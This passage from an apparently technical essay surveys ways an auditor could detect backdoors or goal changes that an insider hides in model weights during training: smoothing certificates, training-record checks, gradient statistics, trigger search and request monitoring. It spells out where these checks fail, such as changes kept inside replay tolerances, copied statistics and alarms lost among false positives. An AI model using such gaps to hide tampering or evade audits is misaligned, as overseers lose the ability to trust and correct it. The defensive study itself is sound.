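Language models may tolerate more noise, since noise of 0.01 per weight rarely harmed a model's safety score in Chen and colleagues' tests. But for a 7-billion-weight model in bfloat16, the one-step tolerance was roughly 0.02, so the noise would have to be 0.2 per weight. In FP32, scaling up the largest measured error by model size gives a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴, so the noise would be 0.001 per weight, which the model might withstand. These are rough extrapolations, and they cover only one accepted step.

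The closest published guarantee protects a watermark, a set of unusual answers to special images that lets an owner recognise a stolen model. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) aimed to make the watermark survive a thief's changes to the weights. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the model, measured the share of watermark answers each copy got right, and took the median. After any weight change shorter than ε, this median can't fall below the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of the same scores for the original model. When ε equals σ, that is about the 16th percentile.

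With σ = 1, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs was guaranteed to still give at least 51% of the watermark answers after any change shorter than 1. The guarantee came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. A length of 1 is substantial, because a targeted change of that length cut a model's ordinary accuracy to 67.1%, and one of length 1.8 cut it to 8.4%.

An auditor could use the same theorem to protect a safety score instead of a watermark. If σ is ten times the length of the change, the tampered model's median score can't be lower than the clean model's 46th percentile. The model may lose much more accuracy, though. Bansal and colleagues added noise during training only when they taught the model the special images, so their results don't show that the model's other abilities would survive noise of that size.

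Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, add noise both during and after federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and a central server combines their updates. After each round, the server shortens the weight vector if it is longer than a limit ρ, then adds noise to every weight. In their tests, 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model voted on each answer. The method guarantees that the vote stays the same when some participants alter their training examples, provided the alterations are small enough.

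Noise during training might seem to solve the accumulation problem, because each later round makes the effect of an earlier change harder to detect. In Xie and colleagues' proof, the bound on the difference between the clean and tampered models shrinks in each clean round by a factor of

2 · Φ(ρ/σ) − 1

But ρ limits the length of the whole weight vector, while σ is the noise on a single weight. For a network whose weight vector has length 55.5, like ResNet-20, reducing the bound by 5% per round would require noise of about 28 per weight. Noise of 0.01 would barely reduce the bound. The proof also assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks don't have. Xie and colleagues tested the method only on single-layer models. In those tests, more training noise gave stronger guarantees but lower accuracy.

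The proof uses a general theorem that may be more helpful to an auditor: processing samples from two probability distributions cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. After adding noise to the finished weights, the auditor could therefore train the model further on inspected data to recover some accuracy, and the 4-point limit would still hold. The limit holds only if the further training uses nothing else the insider could have altered, such as the optimiser's saved averages. The released model would also be the auditor's copy, so users would again have to trust the auditor.

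Noise too weak for the formula to give a useful limit may still disrupt some backdoors, but results are mixed. According to *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), stopping one attack in most rounds with the *CRFL* method reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors withstood noise. They also still worked more than 86% of the time when the researchers capped the largest weights until accuracy fell by 5%.

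Later work extends these guarantees to other attacks. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) randomises both the parameters and the test inputs of language models that started from poisoned weights. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers attacks that change both the training data and the test inputs, with experiments on digits and small photographs. Guarantees against poisoned data would be a useful addition to replay.

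### Checking the training record

The auditor can also test whether a checkpoint shows signs of training on the declared data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023), use the fact that a model temporarily fits its most recent examples unusually well. For an example x and a checkpoint W, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on x

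This number should jump when the model trains on x, then gradually fall. If the checkpoint just after a declared segment shows no jump for that segment's examples, the record is suspect. The auditor only has to compute losses, so the check takes much less compute than replay. With a sample of 1% of the examples, it takes about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training run, assuming that computing a loss takes a third as much compute as training on the same example.

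Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on published models with up to a billion. The check detected checkpoints made by averaging others and records that joined two unrelated training runs. It also gave a close upper estimate of how many declared examples the trainer had left out. The researchers tested omissions of 5%, 50% and 95%, so it's unclear whether the check would catch an insider who replaced 1% of the examples.

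The check can't detect extra examples that the trainer never declared, because the auditor doesn't know which ones to test. Adding 50% more data from the same source had no visible effect on the memorisation results. But it made the weights move further than usual during that segment, as did adding 5% more data from a different source. An auditor could therefore notice a large addition by its effect on the weights, then replay the segment to confirm it. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights, which are what an insider would hide inside a tolerance.

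The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't fix the data in advance.

The gradients recorded during training provide further evidence. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compare statistics from each step with those of an independent reference run. One of these statistics is

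(average gradient)² / [(average gradient)² + variance]

Reversing the signs of a random share s of the gradient's entries multiplies this value by (1 − 2s)². Reversing 10% of the signs lowers it by 36%, but reversing 1% lowers it by only 4%.

The statistics exposed strong tampering of this kind, but could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics. Only replaying parts of the run caught those fabrications. A targeted change inside a tight tolerance would probably also be too small for such statistics to detect. In an earlier example, the tolerance was 6% of the length of a training step. Adding a change of that length at right angles to the step makes the step only 0.2% longer.

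Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and it rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. An auditor with that much computing power could instead do a continuous replay and release the resulting copy.

### Looking for the behaviour itself

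Behavioural tests are more promising for detecting a change of goal than a backdoor. If a changed model misbehaves on 1% of ordinary prompts, 300 random prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one example. The auditor still has to recognise it, and a standard test with harmful requests may miss the misbehaviour, as happened in Rao and colleagues' experiment.

For a backdoor, the auditor would have to find the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities. A million random guesses have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one.

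After a replay, the auditor could multiply the residual by a large number, add it to their own copy of the weights, and test the resulting model. Suppose a one-step residual contains rounding noise of length 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a targeted change of length 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the residual by 10,000 would make the noise about 0.002 per weight, which some models can tolerate. The targeted change would have length 3.3, larger than the backdoor that Garg and colleagues planted in ResNet-20. It might then affect ordinary inputs too, so the auditor might notice it without knowing the trigger. This method would need testing on real residuals, because enlarging a change this much can alter its effects.

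Zhong and Raghunathan's tests showed that monitoring can catch a backdoor when somebody uses it. The backdoors in those tests did not have to fit inside a replay tolerance, so the changes may have been easier to find than an insider's would be. The tests also had a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million requests a day could get 10,000 false alarms a day, and a few uses of a backdoor would be easy to miss among them.

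An auditor's copy from a continuous replay could help sort these alarms. The operator could send each flagged request to both copies and have staff examine the cases where only the trainer's copy behaves badly. Copies that haven't been tampered with also give different answers sometimes, but few of those differences should involve a clearly harmful answer. The second copy would handle only about 1% of the traffic, so it would need little extra computation. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor from poisoned training data, because both copies would have it.
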